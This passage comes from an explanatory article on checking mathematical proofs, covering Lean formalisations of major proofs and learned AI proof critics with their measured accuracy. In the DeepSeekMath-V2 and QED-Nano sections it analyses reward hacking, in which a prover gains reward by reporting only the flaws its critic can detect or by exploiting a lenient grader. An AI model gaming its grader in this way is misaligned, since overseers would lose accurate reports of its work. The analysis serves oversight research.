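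The team formalised the hardest part, a technical statement with precise bounds, in about six months. Commelin announced in a draft post (2022) that they had finished the main theorem on 14 July 2022. The proof was correct apart from small slips, but Scholze wrote in June 2021 that one of them had worried him a little. The argument assumed that, among many equivalent objects, one has the smallest size, but there may be no smallest. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on get as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it, so none of them is the smallest. Fixing the error took only minor changes. Scholze thought that an informal check would probably have missed it, and that it was the kind of oversight he had feared. Because the estimates left so little room, a substantially different constant might have made the whole argument fail.

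Scholze also came to understand his own proof better. While looking for it, he had been unable to keep all its objects in his head at once, and he expected readers to have the same trouble. In Lean, the formalisers could work on one step at a time while the software kept track of what they had assumed and what remained to be shown. Their questions led Scholze to see that the argument works by turning a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the integers. (A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Commelin's team also found a simpler replacement for one of the advanced tools in the original proof.

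Being told only that the proof was correct would have removed Scholze's doubt but taught him none of this. He learned it by working with people who had to understand every step and answering their questions. An AI system that formalised the same proof overnight might make him certain that it was correct without explaining it to him.

### The abc conjecture

In the three cases so far, the experts who examined the proof in detail agreed on what its argument was. The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is harder to resolve because the experts who examined it don't agree on what the argument is.

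The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. For each such sum, r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c, but in 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6 and c is 9. The conjecture states that for any power even slightly larger than 1, only finitely many such sums have c greater than r raised to that power, so c is rarely much larger than r.

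Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers in 2012 that claimed to prove this with a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Experts struggled to read them. In *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, Vesselin Dimitrov told Scientific American that he could follow many of the arguments to some extent but that the overall strategy was "totally elusive".

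Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the strategy for bounding a quantity h, called a height. The idea is to join two copies of a number system by a map that multiplies heights by a large number N, then show that the height is nevertheless unchanged, up to a small error C. If so, Nh ≤ h + C, which gives h ≤ C/(N − 1). The deduction works only if both heights are on the same scale. If moving from one copy to the other also stretches the scale by a factor of N, the inequality no longer bounds h.

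Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the papers with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that the proof broke down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. On their reading, one cannot match up all the copies consistently without a rescaling so large that the final inequality becomes useless. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory into a different one. A journal run by his own institute announced in 2020 that it had accepted the papers and published them in 2021, but most specialists outside his circle remained unconvinced. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and that the Scholze–Stix objection is also wrong, and it offers a repair that neither side accepts.

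Two groups are now trying to use Lean. One is LANA, an international project that ZEN University announced in *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026). Its leaders include Commelin and Adam Topaz from the Liquid Tensor Experiment and Yuichiro Hoshi from Mochizuki's institute. By July 2026 the team had not been able to formalise the disputed step. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They suspended judgement on whether there was a real gap or they had failed to understand the argument.

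The LANA team did narrow the question. In passages from its report that a reader posted under Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), the team agrees that the argument Scholze and Stix examined would fail, but thinks Mochizuki intended a different one. The intended argument depends on a compatibility condition that the team could not prove but did not find obviously false. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who has followed the dispute for years, thinks this is the same gap in the same place, and concludes that the journal's refereeing failed. He calls his view a non-expert one, but his conclusion about the refereeing seems fair. If a team with this much expertise, and with Mochizuki's colleague among its leaders, cannot reconstruct the central step after more than a year of intensive work, the published papers do not give a proof that other experts can check.

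Mochizuki leads the other effort. He considers the logic of the disputed step rather simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it. In April 2026 his group was early in the first of five stages and had an outline of the code for the disputed step. The outline treats large parts of the theory as black boxes. Until someone formalizes those parts, Lean can confirm only that the corollary follows from what the group has assumed about them, and mathematicians may end up disagreeing about those assumptions instead.

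Formalising Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in full would settle the argument over it, but a failed attempt wouldn't show that the claim is wrong. The mathematician Timothy Chow explains why in a comment under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. Someone who claims to have a proof can always blame the formalisers or the software. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture would show that they don't have one, and Chow doubts that anyone believes such a disproof exists. Even a formal proof by some other route would leave open whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture in 2012.

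## How is a learned proof critic trained and used?

Developers train critics mostly on contest problems, because experts can mark the proofs reasonably quickly. One of the best-documented critics is part of DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Earlier that month, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reported no public work that used a language model's scores to train another model to write proofs.

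DeepSeek trained a critic and a prover in alternating rounds. Each round's prover started from the critic, and the next critic started from a model that combined the skills of both. The final model therefore writes proofs and checks them.

### Learning to give the expert's score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so they had it revise them several times. Experts then marked a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a serious gap.

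The critic receives the problem, the proof and these general rules, but no model solution. Shao and colleagues wanted it to work on open problems, where no model solution exists, and they point out that people can find errors without one. Under the rules, a proof that relies on a result from another paper cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result. This makes sense in a contest, but it limits the critic's use on open problems because almost every research paper would fail.

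In training, the critic writes an evaluation that lists any problems and ends with a score. If the expert gave the proof s and the critic gives it s′, the score reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. This reward is 1 if the two scores match, 0.5 if they differ by half a point, and 0 if one rates the proof perfect and the other rates it worthless. The score reward is then multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the evaluation follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

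This reward makes the middle score a safe choice. Suppose the critic assigns a proof a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. Answering 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.6, while answering 0 or 1 gives 0.5. A score of 0.5 may therefore mean that the critic found a small flaw, or that it could not tell whether the proof was good or bad.

### Invented errors and the meta-verifier

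The score reward also doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. Suppose an expert gives 0 to the faulty proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which a student writes both numbers as 2j. A critic that also gives 0 earns the full reward, whether it identifies the repeated letter as the error or misses it and objects to the valid step 2j + 2j = 2(j + j). Training reinforces both responses equally, but anyone who relied on the second critique to repair the proof would change the wrong line.

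Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the errors a critic reports are real and justify its score. Experts marked a set of the critic's evaluations as 0, 0.5 or 1 on those grounds, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their marks. Its mark then became a third factor in the critic's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors are multiplied, the reward is zero if any factor is zero. The critic that objected to the harmless step would now earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, if the meta-verifier recognised the step as harmless.

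The meta-verifier judges the errors that the critic reports. If the critic reports none, the meta-verifier has nothing to assess, and the expert's score is the main sign that the critic has missed something. Meta-verification should therefore make the critic's error reports more reliable, but it does little to prevent the critic from accepting flawed proofs.

The published results fit this. On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critic's evaluations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores matched the experts' no more accurately than before. The rise is weak evidence that the evaluations improved, because the developers had just trained the critic to raise that rating. They report no expert marks for the evaluations it wrote after this training.

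*AdvancedMathBench* uses a variant that relies less on the meta-verifier's own mathematical ability. Its meta-verifier scores each evaluation by how well it agrees with an expert's assessment of the same proof, which should make invented errors easier to spot.

### Rewarding the prover

The simplest way to use the critic is to make its score the prover's reward. Shao and colleagues also wanted the prover to check its own work, but found that it tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them. So they made it write an evaluation after each proof, in the same format as the critic's, and rewarded both parts:

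R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

Here s is the critic's score for the proof, and s′ is now the score the prover gives itself. R_score is still 1 − |s′ − s|, and R_meta is the quality mark for the prover's self-evaluation. The table shows some worked cases, assuming the format is correct.

| Critic's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Quality mark for the self-evaluation | Reward |
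|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

A prover that fails to solve a problem gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and 0 if it claims its proof is correct. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it answers. DeepSeek's instructions to the prover explain the scoring rules and warn, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

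But the second row of the table shows a problem, because s is the critic's assessment and may be wrong. If the prover detects a fatal flaw that the critic misses, reporting it lowers the prover's reward by 0.24. The reward therefore favours reporting only the flaws that the critic can detect, which leaves room for reward hacking.

### Replacing the human markers

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and experts needed more time to mark each proof. Shao and colleagues first helped them by running the critic several times on a proof and giving them a list of suspected errors. They noticed that more runs caught more real errors, and that checking a suspected error was easier than finding one. They then automated the marking:

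1. The critic evaluates the proof n times.
2. For each evaluation that gives 0 or 0.5, the meta-verifier assesses the reported errors m times. The evaluation counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k valid evaluations give the lowest score that any evaluation gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported error survives, it receives 1. In all other cases the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

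The paper gives no values for n, m and k. Suppose that n is 8 and k is 2, and that a proof gets five scores of 1, one of 0.5 and two of 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both zeros, the proof is labelled 0. If it confirms only one of them, the developers discard the proof or ask an expert. If it confirms none of the three scores below 1, the proof is labelled 1.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figures.

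The label 1 is the least reliable, because it records only that repeated checking found no confirmed error. If the critic misses a flaw every time it reads a proof, that proof will always be labeled 1. The next critic then trains on that label and learns to accept similar proofs. When humans marked the proofs, an expert had at least a chance of breaking this cycle.

### Searching for a proof

DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses its critic after training, to search for proofs of hard problems. It first writes 64 proofs and evaluates each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its evaluations, preferring those that report errors. For every pair, it writes a revised proof that tries to fix any problems the evaluation reported, so one round can produce 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its evaluations, or after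 16 rounds.

If every revised proof also gets 64 evaluations, a full search produces more than 8,000 proofs and about half a million evaluations for one problem. The search uses the critic's scores to choose which proofs to keep and when to stop, and its comments to guide revisions. A single model writes and checks all the proofs, so a misunderstanding that leads it to write a false step may also lead it to accept that step.

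### Who graded the results?

Experts marked some of DeepSeekMath-V2's published results, while its own critic marked others.

| Test | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest, 12 problems | Experts | 11 solved, 118 points out of 120 |
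| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the basic half, competitive with it on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Its own critic | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| Problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, 31 problems | Its own critic | Scores improve with more rounds of revision |

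The expert-marked results are good evidence that a prover trained on a critic's scores can learn to write correct proofs. The best human score on the same Putnam paper was 90. The results are also encouraging about the critic. Across the three contests, the system fully solved 20 of 24 problems, and its proofs of all 20 had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, it typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. But the sample is small, and these problems are much easier than the open questions in OpenAI's October release.

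The results marked by the critic are less informative. DeepSeek trained its own prover to score well with this critic, so the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini probably favours DeepSeek's model. On the shortlisted problems, revision raised the critic's scores. Those scores alone can't establish that the proofs improved, but the contest results make it likely that they did.

### A rubric for every problem

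DeepSeek's critic is reference-free, meaning it applies the same general rules to every problem. A rubric-based critic also receives a marking scheme written for the particular problem. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a very small prover of the same name. The model, which they released in April 2026, has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion.

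Google's model Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point rubric for each of about 5,000 collected olympiad-style problems. One problem asks for a proof that a certain sequence eventually repeats. The sequence starts at 1, and each new term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number c. A number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, so the term after m is at most m/2 + 1 + c, which keeps the sequence bounded. Some value must therefore occur twice, and the sequence cycles from then on because each term determines the next.

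The rubric gives one point for the bound on divisors, four for showing that the terms stay bounded and two for explaining why a value must recur. A proof without that explanation gets at most five points. The student may state the bound on divisors without proving it. The rubric thus specifies in advance how much the proof may leave out, which the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment disagreed about.

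Writing a rubric requires knowing roughly what a correct proof looks like, so rubric grading suits training on solved problems better than judging new mathematics. A correct proof that takes an unexpected route can also lose marks under a rubric. Qu and colleagues tried five sets of instructions for their grader. The set under which its marks agreed best with human marks told it to deduct points for omitting a step in the rubric but to give credit for equivalent steps, so the grader had to work out which steps were equivalent.

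During training, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B applied the rubrics. Qu and colleagues chose it by testing how well it compared different attempts at the same problem. They took each attempt's score, subtracted the average for that problem, and did the same with the reference marks. On 438 solutions marked by people, the two figures differed by 1.21 points on average. On solutions more like those in training, the difference was 1.19 points, but those reference marks came from Gemini, not people. A grader six times larger was barely more accurate, and giving the grader a reference solution made the results slightly worse.

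Because this test subtracts the average, it does not detect uniform leniency. A grader that was otherwise accurate but gave every attempt two extra points would look perfect. Such leniency does little harm in training, because the method Qu and colleagues used rewards an attempt for scoring higher than other attempts at the same problem. But a test that misses it cannot measure how often the grader would pass a flawed proof as correct.

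QED-Nano began by imitating proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 had written, which raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 20.4% to 39.5%. Training on the small grader's scores then added only half a point on that benchmark, but raised the score on a second one, ProofBench, from 33.3% to 44.9%. With a long search for each problem, QED-Nano reached 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 62.6% on ProofBench, close to DeepSeekMath-V2's own scores. Gemini 3 Pro graded all these tests. The gain on ProofBench suggests that the prover learned more than the small grader's quirks, but Gemini was not fully independent, since it had also written the training rubrics.

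To check Gemini's marks, an experienced member of the team read QED-Nano's answers to 14 problems, produced with and without the search. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most of them, thought it was sometimes slightly generous, and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The worst disagreement was on a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO, which Gemini gave 7 out of 7 and the evaluator gave 0. The proof used the letter D for a point, redefined it as a sum of squares, and later treated D² as equal to that same sum. It also contained a wrong formula and skipped long calculations.

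The comparison has two weaknesses. For another long calculation with coordinates, the evaluator decided to "simply trust the LLM judge", so their agreement on that proof is not evidence that the judge was right. Also, QED-Nano had been trained to raise its scores from GPT-OSS-20B, not Gemini. Qu and colleagues report no comparison between human marks and GPT-OSS-20B's marks after training, which would have tested more directly whether the prover had learned to exploit its grader.

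### Labels from models and from Lean

The shortage of expert marks also shaped *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built a critic that answers only "true" or "false". The researchers started with contest problems that had official or teacher-approved solutions, along with some students' scripts, and used four language models to produce more proofs. The models reworded or translated existing proofs, wrote new ones from scratch, and filled in key steps that the researchers had removed. The last method was especially useful because its errors resembled human mistakes and were hard to notice.

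Three models then checked each proof, five times in all, and Yang and colleagues kept it only if all five checks agreed. To see whether the agreed labels were right, they sorted the proofs into groups by source, method and the model that wrote them. People checked samples from each group in three stages and dropped the whole group if they agreed with fewer than 75% of the labels at the first stage, 80% at the second or 90% at the third. Twenty-eight groups remained, with 20,904 labelled proofs. Yang and colleagues estimate that this took about 100 hours and saved more than 90% of the time needed to check every proof by hand.

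Some of these labels are probably wrong. A group could pass the last stage with one label in ten incorrect, and people may have checked as few as 30 proofs in a group. If they agreed with 27 of the 30 labels, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Requiring five matching checks also removes the proofs on which models disagree, which are often the most useful for training a critic. Yang and colleagues kept such proofs in their test set, where human experts labelled each one.

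Rewarding a critic for a correct "true" or "false" verdict has the same defect as DeepSeek's original score reward, because the critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Yang and colleagues noticed this when long training made their critic's reasoning repetitive and incoherent. They added a second model that reads the reasoning and cancels the reward if it finds loops, irrelevant text or a hasty conclusion. This stopped the reasoning from deteriorating, but they told the second model to ignore the mathematics, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it would miss an error that the critic invented but described fluently.

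Training raised the largest version's accuracy on the human-labelled test set from 72.5% to 82.4%, and the smallest version's from 71.6% to 76.8%. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used the critic to choose the best of several proofs of the same problem, not to train a prover. The smallest version matched or beat some much stronger general-purpose models at this task.

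Lean can provide labels that depend less on another model's judgment. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 prose proofs and trained critics on them. Lean is needed only to prepare the training data, and the finished critic reads ordinary prose. These critics beat critics trained the same way on PRM800K, an existing collection of human labels, on four of five tests. The researchers did not try the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the gain may come partly from training on proofs rather than from better labels. All of their flawed examples came from mistakes by Anthropic's model Claude, so the critics may be worse at detecting other kinds of error.

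### What large developers disclose

The developers with the strongest mathematical results have published less about their critics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, mentions Lean proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and the computing time used, but no learned critic. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI used one to help train the model or select the results.

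*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a June paper on the Chinese company MiniMax's M3 model, seems to be the most recent detailed account from a large developer. M3 learned to write proofs, check them and repair them in response to criticism. According to MiniMax's blog post of the same title, most of the reward for writing proofs came from a critic, so the developers had to deal with noisy scores, false accepts and reward hacking.

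MiniMax's critic has several layers. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, early layers reject malformed answers and strip out formatting before any model judges the argument. MiniMax designed the system to accept few flawed proofs, even if it rejected some good ones. This is reasonable in training because the prover can make more attempts after a good proof is rejected, but accepting a flawed proof rewards the prover for a bad argument and makes similar ones more likely.

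M3 also uses its critic in a search, where it compares and repairs many candidate proofs, then picks one by tournament. With this search, it scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In a single attempt, it scored 27 and 26, respectively.

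## How accurate are critics on proofs not written to fool them?

The contest scores above measure a prover and a critic working together. To test a critic alone, researchers compare its marks with experts' marks on a fixed set of proofs. Nobody trained a prover to get proofs past the critic being tested, so these conditions are fairly favorable. The results still vary a great deal with who wrote the proofs, how strictly the experts marked them and whether the critic saw a correct solution.

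### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors by hand in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose each error to lose particular marks under the marking scheme. More than a third of the errors were logical gaps, and a quarter were misapplied theorems. Two experts then marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

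To compare models with experts, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of marks:

κ = 1 − D/E

D is the average squared difference between the two marks for the same proof, and E is what that average would be if the marks were paired at random. For example, if D is 2 and E is 8, κ is 0.75. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four points counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one point.

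The two experts reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models matched that. Each model marked every solution 16 times. For some of the models, the table shows the agreement between the model's average mark and the experts' mark, with and without a correct solution and marking scheme to work from.

| Model | With solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
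| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 is too small to mean much with 48 solutions to six problems. The drop to 0.53, the best score without help, is more convincing. It also matters more for oversight, because a new theorem has no marking scheme. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the best critics today may do better.

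With the marking scheme, 18 of the 20 models gave marks that were too high on average. Without it, 11 of the 14 models tested gave marks that were too low. Ospanov and colleagues think that a marking scheme leads weaker models to award most of the points on each line, which would also explain why GPT-5-mini did better without one. Their test design may exaggerate the high marks, because a correct solution with one planted error still matches the official solution almost everywhere, and a critic that only looks for similarities will mark it too generously.

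They also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which a model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judges which argument is fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 but barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The procedure also needs the official solution and marking scheme.

### Olympiad proofs written by models

Most benchmarks use mistakes that models made on their own. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large olympiad set, IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions that Google's internal models wrote for 30 problems. Human experts graded each solution from 0 to 7. In 2025, the best critic sorted the solutions into four categories without seeing a reference solution and got only 54.0% right. Guessing would have scored about 25%.

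Luong and colleagues also built a grader that did have access to reference solutions and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average marks correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 or higher. But its errors on individual proofs partly cancel out in an average over 30 problems, so a critic can rank provers well and still be unreliable at telling whether a particular proof is right.

More recent models do better on a simpler question. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked five models whether each of 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench deserved at least 6 out of 7. The models saw a correct solution to each problem but no marking scheme. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict on 85.5% of the solutions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Two much cheaper open models did about as well. These figures are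 less impressive than they look, because most of the solutions fell below the threshold, and a critic that rejected everything would have scored 71.5%.

Looking at correct and flawed proofs separately is more useful. Grayzel ran three cheap models on all 1,000 solutions and then on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models from 2025 wrote for contest problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced that set, which experts marked on the same 0-to-7 scale. The rates below follow from Grayzel's published figures.

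| Critic | Correct proofs accepted, IMO-GradingBench | Flawed proofs accepted, IMO-GradingBench | Correct proofs accepted, ProofBench | Flawed proofs accepted, ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 10% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 18% | 86% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| At least two of the three accept | 91% | 16% | 82% | 6% |
| All three accept | 78% | 7% | 59% | 2% |

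Gemma had the lowest chance-corrected agreement of the three models on IMO-GradingBench and the highest on ProofBench. It accepted flawed proofs more than three times as often on one set as on the other. A critic's error rate on one set of proofs is therefore a weak guide to its error rate on another, even when both sets contain olympiad problems and experts graded both on the same scale.

Many of the false accepts are also less serious than the table suggests. All three critics accepted 45 flawed solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Human graders had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of them, which usually means that most of the argument was there. Grayzel's critics could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to either pass such a proof or give it almost no credit. Human graders gave the other 13 solutions 3 points or fewer, and these make up about 2% of all the flawed solutions.

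Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested critics without giving them a reference solution. They used IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of olympiad proofs by models, all marked by human experts. On the first two, they counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. They scored critics by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a critic that rejects everything scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 87.7%, and the weakest of the smaller models scored 76.6%.

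The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When told to check each step strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, the NVIDIA study, also found that wording has a large effect, although reinforcement learning can make a critic less sensitive to it. It warns that results from a single benchmark can mislead.

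Yang and colleagues report that their specially trained critic judged proofs more accurately than several leading general-purpose models. Part of the human-labelled test set came from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs marked as correct or incorrect.

### University mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench* goes beyond contest problems. It tests critics on 888 proofs that models wrote for problems from university exams, textbooks and a student contest. Some of the problems are at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Experts with PhD-level training analysed all of each proof, whereas some other benchmarks record only the first error. In a model's proof, the first error is often a slip that a reader could fix, and the fatal error comes later. The critics saw no reference solution.

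GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the correct proofs and 27% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94% and 51%. Claude and Gemini accepted flawed proofs far more often than any critic in Grayzel's tests, probably in part because they had no solution to compare with and the mathematics was more advanced. The researchers also chose proofs that were hard to judge, by having a smaller model check each candidate several times and keeping the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. A critic would probably make fewer mistakes on unselected proofs for the same problems.

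The verdicts are also more accurate than the reasons given for them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

### Which errors do critics miss?

Naik and colleagues read flawed proofs that critics had accepted and found two common patterns. In the first, the critic repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. In their example, the proof combines inequalities in an invalid way and the critic does the same. In the second, the critic fills a gap with its own argument and passes the proof as if the author had supplied that argument. Human referees do something similar when they skip a lemma because they can see how they would prove it.

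One of the proposed remedies is to have the critic try to repair the proof, and reject it if the repair needs a real change. This uses the critic's habit of filling in missing arguments, but has it report them instead of supplying them silently.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts classified the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, and most were ordinary mathematical mistakes. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments or false claims. Another 25 had structural errors, which include incomplete arguments, and 11 addressed the wrong goal or rested on a misreading of the problem. Reasoning errors aren't necessarily the hardest to catch, because they may simply have been the most common.

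GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. Luong and colleagues also saw their grader penalize correct solutions that took an unusual route, and miss mistakes in the overall logic of a proof.

In the NVIDIA study, reinforcement learning improved the critics' scores on proofs but not their precision (the share of accepted solutions that were right) on problems with a known final answer. The researchers conclude that current models often reward style or procedure over valid mathematics. If so, a critic could get better at predicting experts' judgments of typical proofs without getting better at detecting a false step in a well-written one.

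Critics differ in whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting proofs. On *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were plainly lenient, while GPT-5.5 accepted flawed proofs and rejected correct ones at similar rates. In Grayzel's tests, Gemma gave too many marks and DeepSeek too few. The smaller models that Naik and colleagues tested did worse than the larger ones mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. A user can make any of these critics stricter by changing the instructions, but the critic will then reject more correct proofs.

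### How well do human graders agree?

All these scores measure agreement with human marks, so a critic can lose points for disagreeing with a grader who was wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite 90.4% agreement between graders on whether proofs in the Open Proof Corpus are correct. If two graders each err independently on 5% of proofs, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. On that assumption, even a perfect critic would match a single grader only about 95% of the time. The best critics above are perhaps ten points below that limit, though they are about fifteen below 100%.

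Agreement between graders depends on what they have to judge. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, had several people grade 43 questions independently. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, where coin tosses would produce 50% agreement. One person's view of the logic in such proofs is therefore a rather uncertain target for training or testing a critic.

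Benchmarks can reduce this problem by using more expert time. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. They graded problems in their own fields, with two experts assigned to each problem where possible and a third settling disagreements. This removes many careless mistakes, but not differences over how much a proof may leave out.

To examine such disputes, Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 25 solutions that all three critics had passed and the human graders had failed. Its marks matched the human graders' on 15 and the critics' on 10. Its explanations often depended on one judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proof. GPT-5.5 is itself a model, so its marks can't settle which verdicts were right, but the split suggests that some of these false accepts are disputes about standards.

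### How many accepted proofs are correct?

Users of a critic usually want to know how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. This depends on the critic's error rates and on the fraction of submitted proofs that are correct.

Suppose that a share p of the submitted proofs are correct, and that the critic accepts a share a of the correct proofs and a share b of the flawed ones. It then accepts correct proofs amounting to pa of everything submitted, and flawed proofs amounting to (1 − p)b. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

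pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A critic with a = 0.95 and b = 0.10 accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 475 correct proofs and 50 flawed ones, so about 90% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only one in ten is correct, it accepts 95 correct proofs and 90 flawed ones, and that share falls to about 51%, even though the critic's error rates are the same.

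The table applies the formula to this example and to some of the measured rates.

| Critic | Correct proofs accepted (a) | Flawed proofs accepted (b) | Accepted proofs that are correct, if half of those submitted are | The same, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| Three cheap models, all must accept, IMO-GradingBench | 78% | 7% | 92% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, *AdvancedMathBench* | 79% | 27% | 75% | 25% |
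| Claude Opus 4.8, *AdvancedMathBench* | 96% | 62% | 61% | 15% |

When most submissions are flawed, reducing b, the share of flawed proofs a critic accepts, improves the reliability of its approval much more than raising a, the share of correct proofs it accepts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every correct proof, but if only one in ten submitted proofs were correct, about six out of seven that it accepts would be wrong. The three cheap models together reject more than a fifth of the correct proofs, but the proofs they accept are far more likely to be correct.

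The share p is often unknown, and it depends on the problem. A strong prover may solve nearly every question on an undergraduate exam but only a few open problems, so a proof accepted by the same critic is less likely to be correct when the problem is open. A harder proof may also be harder to judge, which would raise b. If the theorem is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is wrong.

### What can repeated checks do?

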